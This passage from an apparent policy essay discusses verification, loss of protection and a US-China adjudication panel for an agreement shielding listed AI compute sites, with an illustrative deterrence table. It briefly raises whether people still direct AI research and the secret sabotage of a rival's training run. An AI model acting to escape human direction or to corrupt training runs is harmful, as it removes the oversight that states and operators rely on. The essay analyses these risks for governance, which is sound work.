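Inspectors could count chips, measure the power a building draws and check its boundaries against satellite pictures. They would have more trouble learning what the chips were computing, because the operator keeps the records and could alter them. They would have the most trouble learning whether people still direct the research, which is the question closest to the threshold. A listed site could also start forbidden work without any visible change to the building, much as Israel feared Iraq would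 do at Osirak.

Protection should therefore depend mainly on things that inspectors can see. A site could lose it by holding more chips than its listing allowed or by turning inspectors away. Only that site should lose protection, because otherwise one company's violation would expose a whole country's hospitals and banks. But the threat of losing protection would be weak if a government could move the forbidden work to another listed building, so the agreement could require a temporary freeze on large training runs at the operator's other sites while inspectors checked them.

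Somebody would also have to decide whether a violation had occurred. The Security Council could not rule against the United States or China, because each has a veto, and neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Mehmood proposes a joint commission for India and Pakistan to settle questions of interpretation, but the two governments discussed a similar body between 2004 and 2008 without creating one. For AI, a standing panel with American and Chinese members and a neutral chair could judge the inspectors' findings, while a separate commission revised the permitted number of chips as methods improved.

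Such a panel could help even if the threatening state did not always obey it. In the earlier example of a new sabotage tool, the threatened state put the chance of sabotage at p = 0.8 if it crossed and q = 0.65 if it complied, and it chose to cross. Suppose the threatening state must first take its accusation to the panel, which clears 80 percent of compliant programs and mistakenly clears 10 percent of those that have crossed. The table uses the same illustrative values as before (B = 40, L = 60 and V = 100).

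| How often the threatening state attacks a program the panel has cleared | p | q | Highest q at which the threatened state complies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.44 | Complies |
| Half the time | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.52 | Complies |
| Nine times in ten | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Crosses |

The calculation assumes that no attack comes before the panel rules. It therefore does not cover secret sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training run, because a government doing this has no reason to ask permission first.

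The two governments would also have to agree what happens if the panel fails to reach a decision in time. If protection lapsed, the threatening state could tell its own panel members to stall. But a state that had crossed the threshold could finish its work while the panel argued if protection continued. The suspension in the sample pledge would also help here, because the site would stay protected but the disputed work would stop until the panel ruled. To discourage accusations meant only to slow a rival, the agreement could require the accuser to stop its own comparable work for the same period.
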